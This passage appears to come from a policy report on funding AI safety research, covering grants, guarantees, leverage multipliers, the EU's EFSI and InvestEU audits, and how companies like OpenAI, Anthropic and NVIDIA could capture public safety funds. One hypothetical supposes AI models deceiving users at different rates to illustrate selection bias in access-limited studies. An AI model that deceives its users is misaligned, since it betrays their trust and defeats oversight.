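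The government can check who owns each contributor, cap the public share and fine companies that collude. These measures would stop crude fraud more easily than they would stop an informal understanding between a few developers who know each other well. The scheme also relies on developers wanting to reduce catastrophic risk, which is why Trout links it to the insurance fees. Without the fees, developers would mostly support research that helped their products. Trout expects the projects to need little vetting, but a public fund should still have independent reviewers check that the projects are safety work.

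### Instruments for each kind of safety work

A project may need different kinds of finance as it develops. For example, a university team could use a grant to discover a monitoring method, enter a staged competition to test it, and then win a procurement contract to use it in a hospital.

| Safety work | Suitable finance | What the recipient must deliver | Who bears most of the loss | Main distortion |
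|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | Multi-year grant | Honest research and published results | The public | Work that appeals to reviewers |
| Early interpretability research | Grant or staged competition, with computing time | Evidence that the method finds planted faults | The public | Secrecy between competing teams |
| Interpretability software | Convertible loan or shares | A product that attracts customers and investors | The fund and other investors | Growth, or sale to a frontier developer |
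| New evaluation methods | Grant or procurement contract | Tests that outsiders can repeat | The public, unless it pays on delivery | Tests that suit the customer |
| Established evaluation company | Ordinary loan | Repayment with interest | The company first, then the lender | Leniency towards paying clients |
| Monitoring tools for AI agents | Procurement contract, then an advance market commitment | A tool that passes hidden tests | The public at first, later the company | Designing for the test |
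| Safe-by-design prototype | Staged competition with computing time | A safety advantage over equally capable models | The public | Larger and more capable models than the research needs |
| Research useful to several developers | Quadratic funding, with independent review | The project that contributors chose | Contributors and the public | Collusion, and a bias towards developers' interests |

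## Calculating leverage

A finance minister who can't afford a large grant programme may hope that a little public money will attract much more from elsewhere. Development bankers call this effect leverage. Nadia Calviño, president of the European Investment Bank (EIB), has claimed that every euro guaranteed by the EU budget mobilises fifteen euros of investment, according to European Business Magazine's *EU and EIB Add €22 Billion to InvestEU*.

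People use the word "leverage" for three arrangements. With gearing, a bank borrows against its own capital to lend more. With a guarantee, a government promises to absorb losses so that other lenders will lend. With co-financing, a fund pays part of a project's cost and other investors pay the rest. Each can increase the money available for safety work that earns income, such as evaluation services. They do very little for alignment theory, because lenders and investors would expect to lose their money.

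### Gearing and callable capital

Gearing is an institution's loans and investments divided by its own capital. A bank with €10 billion of capital that borrows another €40 billion can lend €50 billion, which gives it a gearing of 5.

The capital absorbs losses. If this bank loses 2 percent of its loans, it loses €1 billion, or a tenth of its capital. If it loses 20 percent, it has no capital left. Leaving aside interest income, a bank with a gearing of g runs out of capital when it loses 1/g of its loans, so a highly geared bank has to lend cautiously.

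The governments that own a multilateral bank usually provide its capital in two forms. Paid-in capital is money they have handed over, and callable capital is money they have promised to hand over if the bank needs it to pay its debts. The EIB's member states have subscribed both. Callable capital costs governments nothing at first, but it reassures bondholders, so the bank can borrow more cheaply.

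Suppose governments subscribe €40 billion to a bank, paying in €4 billion and promising the other €36 billion as callable capital. The bank has saved €11 billion from past profits and has lent €60 billion. Its paid-in capital and savings come to €15 billion, so its gearing is 4. If the callable capital counts too, the total is €51 billion and the gearing is about 1.2. Anyone comparing two banks' gearing therefore needs to check what each includes in its capital.

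This bank can't spend any of the €36 billion on safety research because the governments haven't paid that money, and they promised it to protect the bank's creditors. If the bank gave away so much that it needed the governments' money to repay its bonds, taxpayers would be paying for the research during a financial crisis.

A bank could still lend a small part of its money to research that will probably earn nothing. If the bank with €10 billion of capital lent 1 percent of its €50 billion to such projects and lost 80 percent of that, it would lose €400 million. It would survive, but it would have to cut its other lending by about €2 billion to keep its gearing at 5. A €400 million grant from the state budget would support the same research without shrinking the bank.

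### A first-loss guarantee

A first-loss guarantee is a public promise to bear the first losses on a set of loans, up to a fixed amount. Suppose a government gives banks a €100 million guarantee that covers losses of up to 20 percent of a loan portfolio. The banks can then lend €500 million. If the loans pay for half the cost of the projects and the project owners pay the rest, total investment is €1 billion.

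The multiplier is the total investment that an institution counts as mobilised, divided by the public contribution. For a guarantee, it is

multiplier = (1 / share of the loans covered) × (1 / share of project costs paid by the loans)

In the example this is (1 / 0.2) × (1 / 0.5) = 10.

The government doesn't expect to pay out the full €100 million, because most borrowers repay. If the banks lose 3 percent of what they lend, the guarantee costs €15 million. The other €85 million is there in case losses are unexpectedly high.

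A guarantee supports less lending when the research earns nothing. Suppose the banks expect to lose 80 percent of the money they lend to alignment theorists. A guarantee for the first 20 percent would still leave them with an expected loss of 60 percent, so they wouldn't lend unless the guarantee covered the whole expected loss. €100 million would then support 100 / 0.8 = €125 million in loans and at most €250 million of investment.

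The table shows how much investment the same €100 million guarantee can support at different loss rates, assuming that losses turn out as expected and loans always cover half of project costs.

| Share of lending lost | Loans supported | Total investment | Multiplier | Cost of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | €500 million | €1 billion | 10 | €15 million |
| 50% | €200 million | €400 million | 4 | €100 million |
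| 80% | €125 million | €250 million | 2.5 | €100 million |

The last row is optimistic. Banks would want some protection against losses above 80 percent, which would reduce the lending further. Someone would also have to provide the other €125 million of project costs with no prospect of a return, and a charity willing to do that would probably have given the money without a guarantee.

In that row, the banks lend €125 million, the researchers repay €25 million and the government pays the remaining €100 million. The researchers keep €100 million, the same amount they would have received from a €100 million grant. But with the guarantee, someone also has to pay for credit checks, loan contracts and the banks' fees, and most of the research groups have to default on their debts.

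A guarantee could help an evaluation company that has signed contracts but no property to offer as security. If banks expected to lose 5 percent of the money they lent to such companies, a €10 million guarantee covering losses up to 20 percent of the amount lent would support €50 million in loans and cost about €2.5 million. The main limit would be how many evaluation companies want to borrow.

### Audits of the European Fund for Strategic Investments

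The EU and the EIB used guarantees on a very large scale in the European Fund for Strategic Investments (EFSI), which they launched in 2015 to revive investment after the financial crisis. By the end of 2017 its backing totalled €33.5 billion, made up of a €26 billion guarantee from the EU budget and €7.5 billion of the EIB's own money.

EFSI's designers expected this sum to support €100 billion of financing from the EIB and its sister institution, the European Investment Fund, which backs smaller companies. That is a multiplier of 3. They expected other investors to bring the total to €500 billion, a further multiplier of 5, which makes the combined multiplier 15.

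The European Court of Auditors found in *European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2019) that the EIB counted the whole eligible cost of each project as mobilised, no matter who had paid or when they had agreed to. In one infrastructure project, the EIB first approved a loan for about 29 percent of the cost, then cut it to about 9 percent, and investors who were already involved made up the difference. The EIB reported a multiplier of about 53 and counted the full cost of the project, including money that others had secured before the bank became involved.

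A public bank scores higher on this measure when it lends less. When the loan fell from 29 to 9 percent of the project's cost, the ratio of total investment to the loan rose from about 3.4 to about 11, although the project was the same size.

The auditors also found double counting. The EIB put €125 million into a national fund that invested in other funds. It took on risk in only eight of the 23 growth funds in the portfolio, but it counted the value of all 23 and reported €3.8 billion of investment. The EIB and the European Investment Fund had also invested directly in two of the same funds, and they reported another €1.1 billion for those investments. Together they claimed €4.9 billion from €194 million, a multiplier of 25. The auditors estimated €1 billion, a multiplier of 5.

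Published figures differ partly because their definitions differ. For other EU schemes, the European Commission reported a "leverage effect", which is the finance that reaches the recipients divided by the EU's contribution. EFSI's multiplier also includes money that the recipients and other investors add, so it is generally higher. For the €100 million guarantee in the example, the leverage effect is 5 and the multiplier is 10.

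The EIB's head disputed the 2019 audit's methods, and the Commission said the auditors lacked "the full picture", according to Science|Business' *Auditors say Commission and EIB exaggerated benefits of the Juncker Plan* (2019). (The "Juncker Plan" was the wider investment plan that included EFSI.) But a second audit, the European Court of Auditors' *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025), found larger problems. The EIB Group had reported €503 billion of investment by the end of 2022, just above the target. The auditors estimated this figure was €131 billion too high.

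| Cause of the error | Effect on the reported total |
|---|---|
| Counting investment from money that had not reached the final recipients | +€77.4 billion |
| Counting investment that belonged to other EU schemes | +€46.1 billion |
| Not adjusting for partly cancelled loans | +€7.4 billion |
| Using an early cut-off date for some loans | +€2.0 billion |
| Not updating the figures for completed projects | −€2.2 billion |

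The largest error came from €7.8 billion that banks and investment funds had agreed to pass on but hadn't yet. The EIB Group estimated that this money would lead to €77.4 billion of investment and included this estimate in its total. In budget documents, the Commission then described the total as investments that recipients had made.

Removing the €131 billion leaves €372 billion. The EIB Group reported a multiplier of about 16 for the end of 2022, so the corrected figure is about 12 if the public contribution stays the same. The auditors still concluded that EFSI had contributed substantially to closing Europe's investment gap.

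EFSI's record is poor evidence for what a guarantee could do for exploratory research, though. By the end of 2023, calls on the guarantee totaled only €309 million, compared with €85 billion of signed financing. More losses may follow, since some of the financing runs until 2080. But the EIB considers a loan unusually risky when it expects to lose more than 2 percent of it. A multiplier from such loans can't be applied to research where lenders expect to lose 80 percent.

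### InvestEU

InvestEU replaced EFSI for 2021 to 2027 and combined 14 EU schemes. The EIB Group manages 75 percent of the InvestEU guarantee, according to the European Commission's *InvestEU interim evaluation* (2024). The European Commission (2024) expected the programme to have mobilised about €218 billion by the end of 2023, with 65 percent from private sources and a multiplier of 14.76.

The Commission was evaluating its own programme, so an independent audit would be better evidence. The European Court of Auditors' *Indicative timetable of publication of reports from January 2026 to December 2026* (2026) lists none for InvestEU. The closest independent check is the 2025 audit of its predecessor, EFSI, which included recommendations for InvestEU.

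The auditors asked the Commission to stop crediting InvestEU with investment from other EU schemes and to adjust its estimates for partly cancelled loans. They set a deadline of 2026 for both changes. They also recommended counting only money that has reached the final recipients, but only for future programmes, not for InvestEU. Undisbursed money caused the largest error in EFSI's figures, so InvestEU's total could have the same error even if the Commission makes both changes.

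InvestEU's multiplier also depends on what counts as the public contribution. In December 2025, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2005* (2025) amended the programme's rules to make more use of the EU's guarantee. According to the European Parliament, the guarantee is now about €29 billion, with 40 percent of it, or about €11.6 billion, set aside to cover losses. The same amount of investment that gives a multiplier of 14.76 per euro of guarantee gives about 37 per euro set aside.

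Setting aside 40 percent is reasonable if the EU expects to pay out less than that. For the research loans in the earlier example, the government expected to pay out the whole guarantee, so it would have to set aside the full €100 million from the start, as it would for a grant.

### Projects that would have gone ahead anyway

Even a carefully calculated multiplier can include projects that didn't need public money. For their 2019 report, the auditors surveyed recipients of EFSI financing for infrastructure and innovation. Of the 86 who replied, 27 said they could have financed their whole project from other sources. Most of the 27 had chosen the EIB because it was cheaper.

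One recipient was a gas company that borrowed from the EIB to pay for around half of its investment programme. The EIB argued that the loan was riskier than its normal lending and would attract other lenders. But the company had recently sold €0.9 billion of bonds, and its representatives told the auditors that they could have raised the money elsewhere, although the EIB had offered a longer loan on better terms.

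A multiplier that allows for additionality would be:

additional multiplier = (investment counted − investment that would have happened anyway) / public contribution

In the guarantee example, suppose that 31 percent of the €1 billion, the same share as in the survey, would have gone ahead in full without the guarantee. The additional investment is then €690 million, and the multiplier falls from 10 to 6.9.

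Public money may also enlarge a project that would have gone ahead anyway. The 2025 audit gives the example of a €15,000 project that would have cost €10,000 without EFSI. Only €5,000 of the investment is additional, but the EIB's method counts all €15,000. If the remaining projects in the guarantee example would all have gone ahead at two-thirds of their size without the guarantee, the additional investment falls to €230 million and the multiplier to 2.3.

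These figures show how sensitive a multiplier is, but they can't be used to correct EFSI's actual total, because the survey counted projects rather than euros and recipients may not know what a bank would have offered them. The other 59 respondents said they couldn't have carried out their projects without EFSI, or at least not at the same scale or speed. Banks and investment managers who handled EFSI money were also positive. For example, 11 of the 12 equity managers the auditors questioned for the 2025 report said public backing had attracted other investors. But they had benefited from the programme, and the sample wasn't representative.

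The EIB says in its own method that EFSI's effect on investment "cannot be conclusively proven". The Commission considered a statistical study of this effect but hadn't done one by the end of 2024, saying it lacked suitable data. The auditors had recommended in 2019 that, before approving a project, the EIB assess whether its money was likely to replace other finance. A safety fund could do this by asking applicants for the budgets and investor offers they had before applying.

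The problem is likely to be worse for AI safety, because the applicants with the most money to add are frontier developers. If a fund gives €10 million towards a €100 million testing programme that a developer had already approved, the multiplier is 10 but the grant produces no additional investment. If the fund gives the same amount to theorists who have no other funder, all the research is additional but the multiplier is only 1, so a fund that ranked projects by their multiplier would choose the developer.

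Large investment rounds also produce high multipliers. If Sovereign AI put its usual maximum of £10 million into the chip company Fractile's round of more than £500 million, it could claim a multiplier of more than 50 for a contribution that Fractile probably didn't need.

### Borrowing against future pledges

Governments can also get money to a programme sooner by borrowing against what they have promised to pay later. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) does this for vaccines. Governments make binding pledges to pay IFFIm over many years. It sells bonds, spends the proceeds on vaccination in poorer countries, and repays the bonds with the governments' payments.

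Suppose governments pledge €50 million a year to a safety fund for ten years, and the fund can borrow at 3 percent. The amount it can raise today is

50 × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁰) / 0.03 ≈ €427 million

The governments still pay €500 million in total, but €73 million of that goes to bondholders as interest, so the fund gets money earlier without getting more of it.

Borrowing to fund research earlier is worth the interest if delay reduces the value of the work by more than 3 percent a year. If €1.10 of research next year would do only as much good as €1 of research today, the ten yearly payments would do as much good as about €307 million spent today, and the fund could do 39 percent more good by borrowing. If delay made no difference, the fund would do better to spend the full €500 million as it arrived.

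The argument for borrowing is strong for vaccines, because a vaccine that arrives in five years cannot help a child who dies of measles this year. It could also be strong for safety research if developers are likely to deploy dangerous systems before research funded more slowly is finished. Large purchases are another reason to borrow, since a laboratory receiving €50 million a year would have to save for six years to buy a €300 million computing cluster.

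There are also good reasons to wait. If the field has too few researchers to spend €427 million well, much of the money will go to weak projects or go unspent. Computing may also become cheaper. If its price falls by 20 percent a year, the same budget will buy 25 percent more of it next year. Researchers will know more about which methods work, and a fund can only act on what they learn if it has money left.

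If a fund borrowed against only half of each pledge, it would have about €213 million immediately and €25 million a year for the next ten years. Some of the €213 million could pay for equipment and training, which would help the field use the later payments.

Borrowing also gives researchers some security, because a minister can't cut next year's payment without breaking a promise that bondholders rely on. But the governments would have to keep paying even if they closed the fund because its research was poor. If a government can borrow at a lower interest rate than the fund, it could save money by borrowing directly and giving the fund the cash. At 2.5 percent, the same ten payments would raise about €438 million, or €11 million more.

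### SPRIND's 30 percent rule

Germany's innovation agency SPRIND uses co-financing to test whether a company is commercially promising. It can buy shares or make convertible loans when the private market doesn't offer a start-up enough money. New private investors must provide at least 30 percent of the funding round (SPRIND, 2026). They also lead the round and negotiate the terms, and SPRIND invests on the same terms.

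In a €10 million round, private investors would have to provide at least €3 million and SPRIND could provide up to €7 million. At the minimum private share, the multiplier is 10 / 7, or about 1.4. But this figure is easier to trust than EFSI's, because everyone can see how much each investor put in. The rule also makes it harder for officials to overpay for a company they like, because private investors with their own money at risk have to agree on the price.

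For safety work, the main effect is to exclude anything that investors don't expect to make money from. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use a simple formula for how an investor values a risky project:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation of the return

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the return is, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. The expected return includes only what the investor receives, unless someone adds the effects on other people.

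Suppose an evaluation company offers an expected profit of €3 million with a standard deviation of €4 million. For an investor with a λ of 0.5, the investment is worth 3 − (0.5 × 4) = €1 million, so the investor might lead the round. An alignment theory project with no income has a negative expected profit, so no cautious investor will lead its round, however much the public would benefit. SPRIND's 70 percent doesn't help, because SPRIND invests on the same terms as the private investors and doesn't absorb their losses.

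Some safety companies could meet the rule. Tomei and colleagues expect demand for services such as auditing and insurance, because businesses are reluctant to use AI systems whose risks they can't measure. SPRIND's list of AI topics includes detecting deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. Banks and media companies have obvious reasons to pay for deepfake detection.

The rule could also change what these companies do. The lead investor negotiates the terms, and may object if the public fund wants a company to publish its testing methods or license them to competitors. Founders who know this may choose a product that is easier to keep secret. Good companies could also miss out on public money during a slump in venture capital, when private investors are scarce and that money would add the most.

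SPRIND doesn't apply the rule to everything it funds. It offers up to €1 million to young companies that can't yet raise enough privately, and its competitions pay teams through research contracts. It also pays part of the cost of expensive research and development, usually less than €10 million but sometimes up to €35 million. Private investors cover the rest, and the company repays SPRIND only if it succeeds, for instance by going public or being sold.

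A safety fund could similarly require private investment when it buys shares in an evaluation company, but not when it awards research grants. It should also decide who counts as a private investor. A frontier developer could easily provide 30 percent of a small company's funding round, and would gain influence over a company that might later test its models.

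## How AI companies can capture a public fund

A frontier developer can benefit from a public safety fund without winning a grant. If the fund relies on the company for money, computing power, models or staff, the company may be able to influence which topics the fund supports, who reviews proposals and what researchers publish. This dependence alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

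Three British programmes rely on companies for support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon back the Alignment Project. OpenAI and Anthropic also support a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and NVIDIA has promised computing power for safety research. The published documents disclose only some of the companies' contributions, and they don't show that any company has changed a funding decision.

### Cash for the Alignment Project

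A company that gives cash to a public fund could influence which topics or projects the fund supports. It could also affect later decisions without asking for anything, because fund managers who hope for another donation may avoid research that would embarrass the company.

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new backers raised the total to £27 million, and the institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. That is an average of £450,000 per project.

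| Company | Published contribution | Share of the £27 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million in cash | 21% |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in computing credits | Up to 19%, if the total includes credits |
| Anthropic | No figure in the announcement | Unknown |
| Microsoft | No figure in the announcement | Unknown |

Amazon's figure of £5 million in credits comes from the project's launch, which Tech.eu covered in *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI*. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation that helps fund the project, describes that figure as a maximum. If the £27 million includes the credits, OpenAI and Amazon supplied up to 39 percent of it. If the credits are extra, they supplied up to a third of £32 million. Counting Anthropic's and Microsoft's contributions could raise the companies' share in either case.

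OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant doesn't influence the selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that can receive money. The timing supports this for the first round, because applications closed in September 2025, before OpenAI joined. Its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects of average size. Anthropic and Amazon backed the fund from the start, so they had more opportunity to influence the research priorities, but there is no published evidence that they did.

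Research sponsors, who are staff at the UK AI Security Institute, made the first and largest cut to the Alignment Project's applications, leaving 101 for the second stage. They then helped these applicants improve their proposals. The institute's document *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* says that a panel independent of the sponsors would assess the full proposals and a selection board would make the decisions. The institute also promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

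However, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Canada's AI safety institute had a legitimate reason to do this, because it reserved its contribution of up to $1 million for Canadian research and needed to check where applicants worked. But the rule also applies to companies, and the guidance doesn't explain what happens if a company and the panel disagree.

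Suppose the panel ranks ten projects of equal cost and public money can pay for the first five. A company offers to pay for two more. If it must fund the sixth and seventh, it has no influence over the selection. If it can choose any two of the remaining five, it may pick the ninth and tenth because they would help its products. If it instead pays for two of the top five, public money is freed for the sixth and seventh, and the final list is the same as if the company had no choice.

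An auditor could look for projects that won money despite a low rank and check whether a company paid for them. They could also compare the list of priority topics before and after a company joined the fund. Neither check would reveal good researchers who never applied because they expected to be turned down.

The selection criteria also gave industry some weight. Proposals had to be "actionable", and that test included how the research met industry or regulatory needs. A theorist could probably pass it by explaining how a regulator might use the work. But reviewers who cared mainly about industry's needs could reject research that made a company's preferred approach look unsafe.

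One of the three projects featured in the institute's announcement also shows how safety research can benefit developers. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method that may make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. They will also test whether a related change speeds up training and improves performance. Frontier developers would welcome those improvements, but the project has a clear safety purpose, so the benefit to industry isn't evidence of capture.

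### Credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

Computing and model credits are in-kind contributions that researchers can spend only on the donor's products or on services it has approved. They can therefore affect which methods researchers use.

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. According to a government description reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The companies could therefore supply two thirds of the lab's nominal £300 million.

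The face value of credits exaggerates what the companies give up. If each £1 of credit costs them 30p to supply, their £200 million in credits costs them £60 million, or 38 percent of the combined cost to them and the government. The credits may also be worth less to the lab than their face value. If the lab would have spent only £40 million in cash on the same services, the companies are in effect providing 29 percent of its resources. Only the government's money can pay for biologists and laboratory equipment, which gives ministers more control than the nominal shares imply.

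Free credits can still lead researchers to worse methods. For example, a manager who is short of cash might choose a detection system that uses £2 million of OpenAI credits and catches 80 percent of outbreaks over one that costs £500,000 in cash and catches 85 percent. When the credits run out, the lab may have to pay full price to keep the system running, and OpenAI will have gained a customer. If the lab's scientists regularly chose donors' models for work they had previously done better with other tools, that would suggest the credits were distorting their choices.

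The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, both of which involve finding uses for advanced AI. The government's description also mentions risks that AI itself creates, but the first tasks it lists don't include measuring how much the donors' models could help someone build a biological weapon, which would be more awkward research for the donors.

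This choice has a reasonable explanation. Vaccines and early warning help against natural outbreaks as well as attacks, and the AI Security Institute already tests advanced models. The institute's extra £120 million came in the same package as the lab, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Nothing in the announcement suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic asked the lab to avoid the subject. A better test will come when the lab's scientists propose a study that could harm a donor's reputation.

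The lab will be an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. When the government announced the lab, it had not named the committee's members or explained whether the companies could withdraw their credits if they disliked a project. The lab's independence will depend a good deal on those details.

### NVIDIA's computing pledge

CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, announced a still larger contribution on 14 October 2026. The company promised computing worth $50 million a year for five years. That is about £37 million a year at the exchange rate in Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* (£100 million to $134 million), which is more than the whole first round of the Alignment Project. At $2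 per chip hour, $50 million would keep about 2,850 chips running all year.

NVIDIA says in its statement that the computing will be dedicated to research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider British research community, and some will go to Imperial College London and two university-led laboratories, BOLD and SOFAIR. NVIDIA will pay for access through its British cloud partners. It hasn't yet agreed on the providers or commercial terms, and it doesn't explain in the statement who will choose the projects.

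NVIDIA has several commercial interests in how researchers use the computing power. The payments will support cloud companies that rent out NVIDIA's hardware. Some of the research will use OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents securely, and tests built around it could encourage other organisations to adopt it. Researchers might also be reluctant to propose chips that limit what their owners can do with them, since such limits could reduce NVIDIA's sales.

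NVIDIA and its partners have not started choosing projects, so these remain only risks. Warning signs would include requiring projects to use OpenShell when other software would work as well, and excluding research on controls built into chips. It is also unclear what would count as safety work, because NVIDIA describes SOFAIR as exploring new AI architectures and easier ways to develop AI, which could increase capability without improving safety.

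NVIDIA's pledge may matter to ministers for reasons other than research. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the company also plans to invest in five British start-ups. A government that hopes for more investment has a reason to avoid offending NVIDIA, even if the company never makes a demand.

### Access to models

Developers of closed models decide who can study them, which versions outsiders can see and whether the usual safeguards are switched off. A company can block a study by refusing access, or grant access only if researchers let it approve the results before publication.

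Suppose a fund wants to compare how often five companies' models try to deceive their users. The true rates are 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40 percent, but the companies with the two worst models refuse access. Researchers will report an average of 10 percent when the true average is 20 percent. A reader who doesn't know about the refusals will be misled, even though nobody has falsified anything.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that companies' terms of service can deter independent testing even when a model is publicly available. Researchers who try to make a model misbehave may lose their accounts or face legal threats. Companies' own access programmes can help, but the paper warns that companies may favour the researchers they want to work with.

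The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" as a benefit of working there. That access makes its tests more useful, but it also gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with developers, who could withdraw it. If a company delayed or ended access soon after a critical report, that would suggest it was using access as a threat. One refusal wouldn't prove much, because the company may have a real security concern.

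Publication terms are easier to check. The Alignment Project's guidance for applicants says any restrictions will depend on the project and the source of its money, and projects with venture capital may have to consider commercially sensitive information. It advises researchers to clarify the funder's requirements before sharing results. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* adds that other funders may attach their own grant terms. A short delay to fix a dangerous security flaw would be reasonable, but a clause that let a company block an unfavourable finding would give it control over part of the fund's results.

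### Advisers, reviewers and staff

Experts with ties to AI companies could influence how a fund sets priorities or compares proposals. Many would sincerely believe the advice they gave, as in cultural capture.

The Alignment Project has a team of advisers to "guide the direction and research focus". They include Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The project also lists a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, although it marks her position as to be confirmed. Another adviser is Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero won one of the 60 grants. That shows how easily conflicts of interest arise in a small field, though it isn't industry capture. The published selection rules don't give the advisers a vote on individual projects.

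A fund could look for bias by comparing the scores given by reviewers with and without company ties. Suppose both groups give most proposals an average of 70 points, but on proposals to test OpenAI's models, reviewers with ties to OpenAI give an average of 60 and the others give 75. A gap of that size would be worrying over many proposals, but could easily be chance over two or three.

Staff who move between companies and public bodies raise similar concerns. The AI Security Institute has hired more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People from these companies know how frontier models work, which few outsiders do, but they may also bring their former employers' assumptions or hold shares whose value depends on the companies they test.

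Fund officials who later join AI companies may favor those companies before they change jobs. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. A fund could check its own records for this pattern by comparing how officials treated their future employers with how they treated other applicants.

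The announcement of the Biosecurity Lab included praise from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that he was previously the Prime Minister's AI adviser. His move to Anthropic doesn't show that he influenced the lab's design or Anthropic's role in it.

### Recipients who hope to sell to developers

A fund could exclude AI companies from its decisions and still support researchers who want to please those companies. A start-up that hopes to sell its tests to a frontier developer, or to be acquired by one, has a reason to look for faults that the developer can easily fix, and to report serious ones privately.

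The Alignment Project accepts applications from companies, which may receive venture capital instead of a grant. Their investors may then press them to find customers. If evaluators under contract to a developer reported fewer serious faults in a model than other evaluators did, the fund would have grounds to investigate.

University researchers face a weaker version of this pressure because they may want a job at a frontier developer. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A student who expects to apply to three or four companies may not want to spend years criticising one of them, though most of these graduates probably weren't thinking about future employers when they chose each experiment.

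### Evidence from medical research

Medicine has the best evidence on how industry money relates to research findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

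Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, at that first ratio about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results.

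Poor methods didn't explain the difference, since the sponsored studies did about as well on standard checks for bias and were better at blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment. Part of the difference could arise because companies choose promising products to test. But a company can also compare its drug with a weak alternative or leave an unfavourable trial unpublished, and a reviewer who sees only the published method may find nothing wrong.

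An AI company that hires an evaluator to test its own model is much like a drug company paying for a trial. It benefits from a favourable result and may be able to choose the test. The Cochrane evidence is a good reason to distrust reassuring results from these evaluations, although the effect of funding on results could be much larger or smaller for AI.

The comparison is weaker for the Alignment Project because a public body runs the fund that companies contribute to, and many of the projects don't test a donor's product. When a project tries to prove a theorem, a company can't easily bias the result, because other mathematicians can check the proof. It could still influence which theorems people try to prove. The Cochrane review can't measure that influence, because it compares the findings of studies that were carried out.

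### Evidence from AI research and policy

Studies of AI research have found extensive dependence on companies, but they provide less evidence on whether this dependence changes the findings. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) examined computer-science faculty at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. The paper compared this funding with the tobacco industry's funding of academics, but it didn't test whether the funded researchers reached different conclusions from their colleagues.

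Universities also depend on companies for computing and models. Ahmed and colleagues found that industry produced 96 percent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 percent in 2010. Industry models in 2021 were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. Besiroglu and colleagues argued in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that this gap could make it harder for academics to scrutinise the most advanced systems. The gap has also encouraged academics to build on models that companies release.

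This evidence applies fairly directly to computing credits and model access, because a safety fund's researchers need the same resources. It shows that companies could influence the research agenda, but not that they have used this power against safety. Academics may choose industry's models simply because they are the best available.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences the regulation of general-purpose AI in the United States. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and academic capture in 10. Information management, in which companies control what policymakers learn, came up in nine, and cultural capture through status in seven.

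The interviews are useful for deciding what to look for. Most of these experts were concerned about influence over which problems reach the agenda, while a fund's critics may concentrate on who won the grants. The numbers don't measure how often capture happens, because they count interviews in which experts raised a channel, and 17 people who already study or work in AI policy aren't a representative sample. Companies also have a stronger reason to intervene in regulation than in a research fund, since a strict rule could cost them far more than an embarrassing paper.

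### The case for working with companies

Outsiders can't study the inside of a closed frontier model unless its developer cooperates. Models with freely available parameters are useful for developing methods, but a method that finds deception in one may fail on a more capable closed model. A fund that refused all help from developers would protect its independence, but it wouldn't know whether its research worked on the systems of greatest concern.

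OpenAI makes this argument for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. It also says that companies have no advantage in many other kinds of research, and that outside teams should explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Much of the Alignment Project's research is of this second kind. In one project, researchers at Yale and MIT use economic theory to study the rules and incentives around AI systems, and they can do much of this work without a company's permission.

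A public fund has less reason to accept AI companies' money than to accept access to their models. OpenAI's £5.6 million is less than 5 percent of the AI Security Institute's extra £120 million. Ministers could have replaced that money, whereas a government can't buy access to a model that its owner refuses to share. Pooling companies' contributions could reduce the influence of any one donor, but the fund would still need to negotiate access with each developer.

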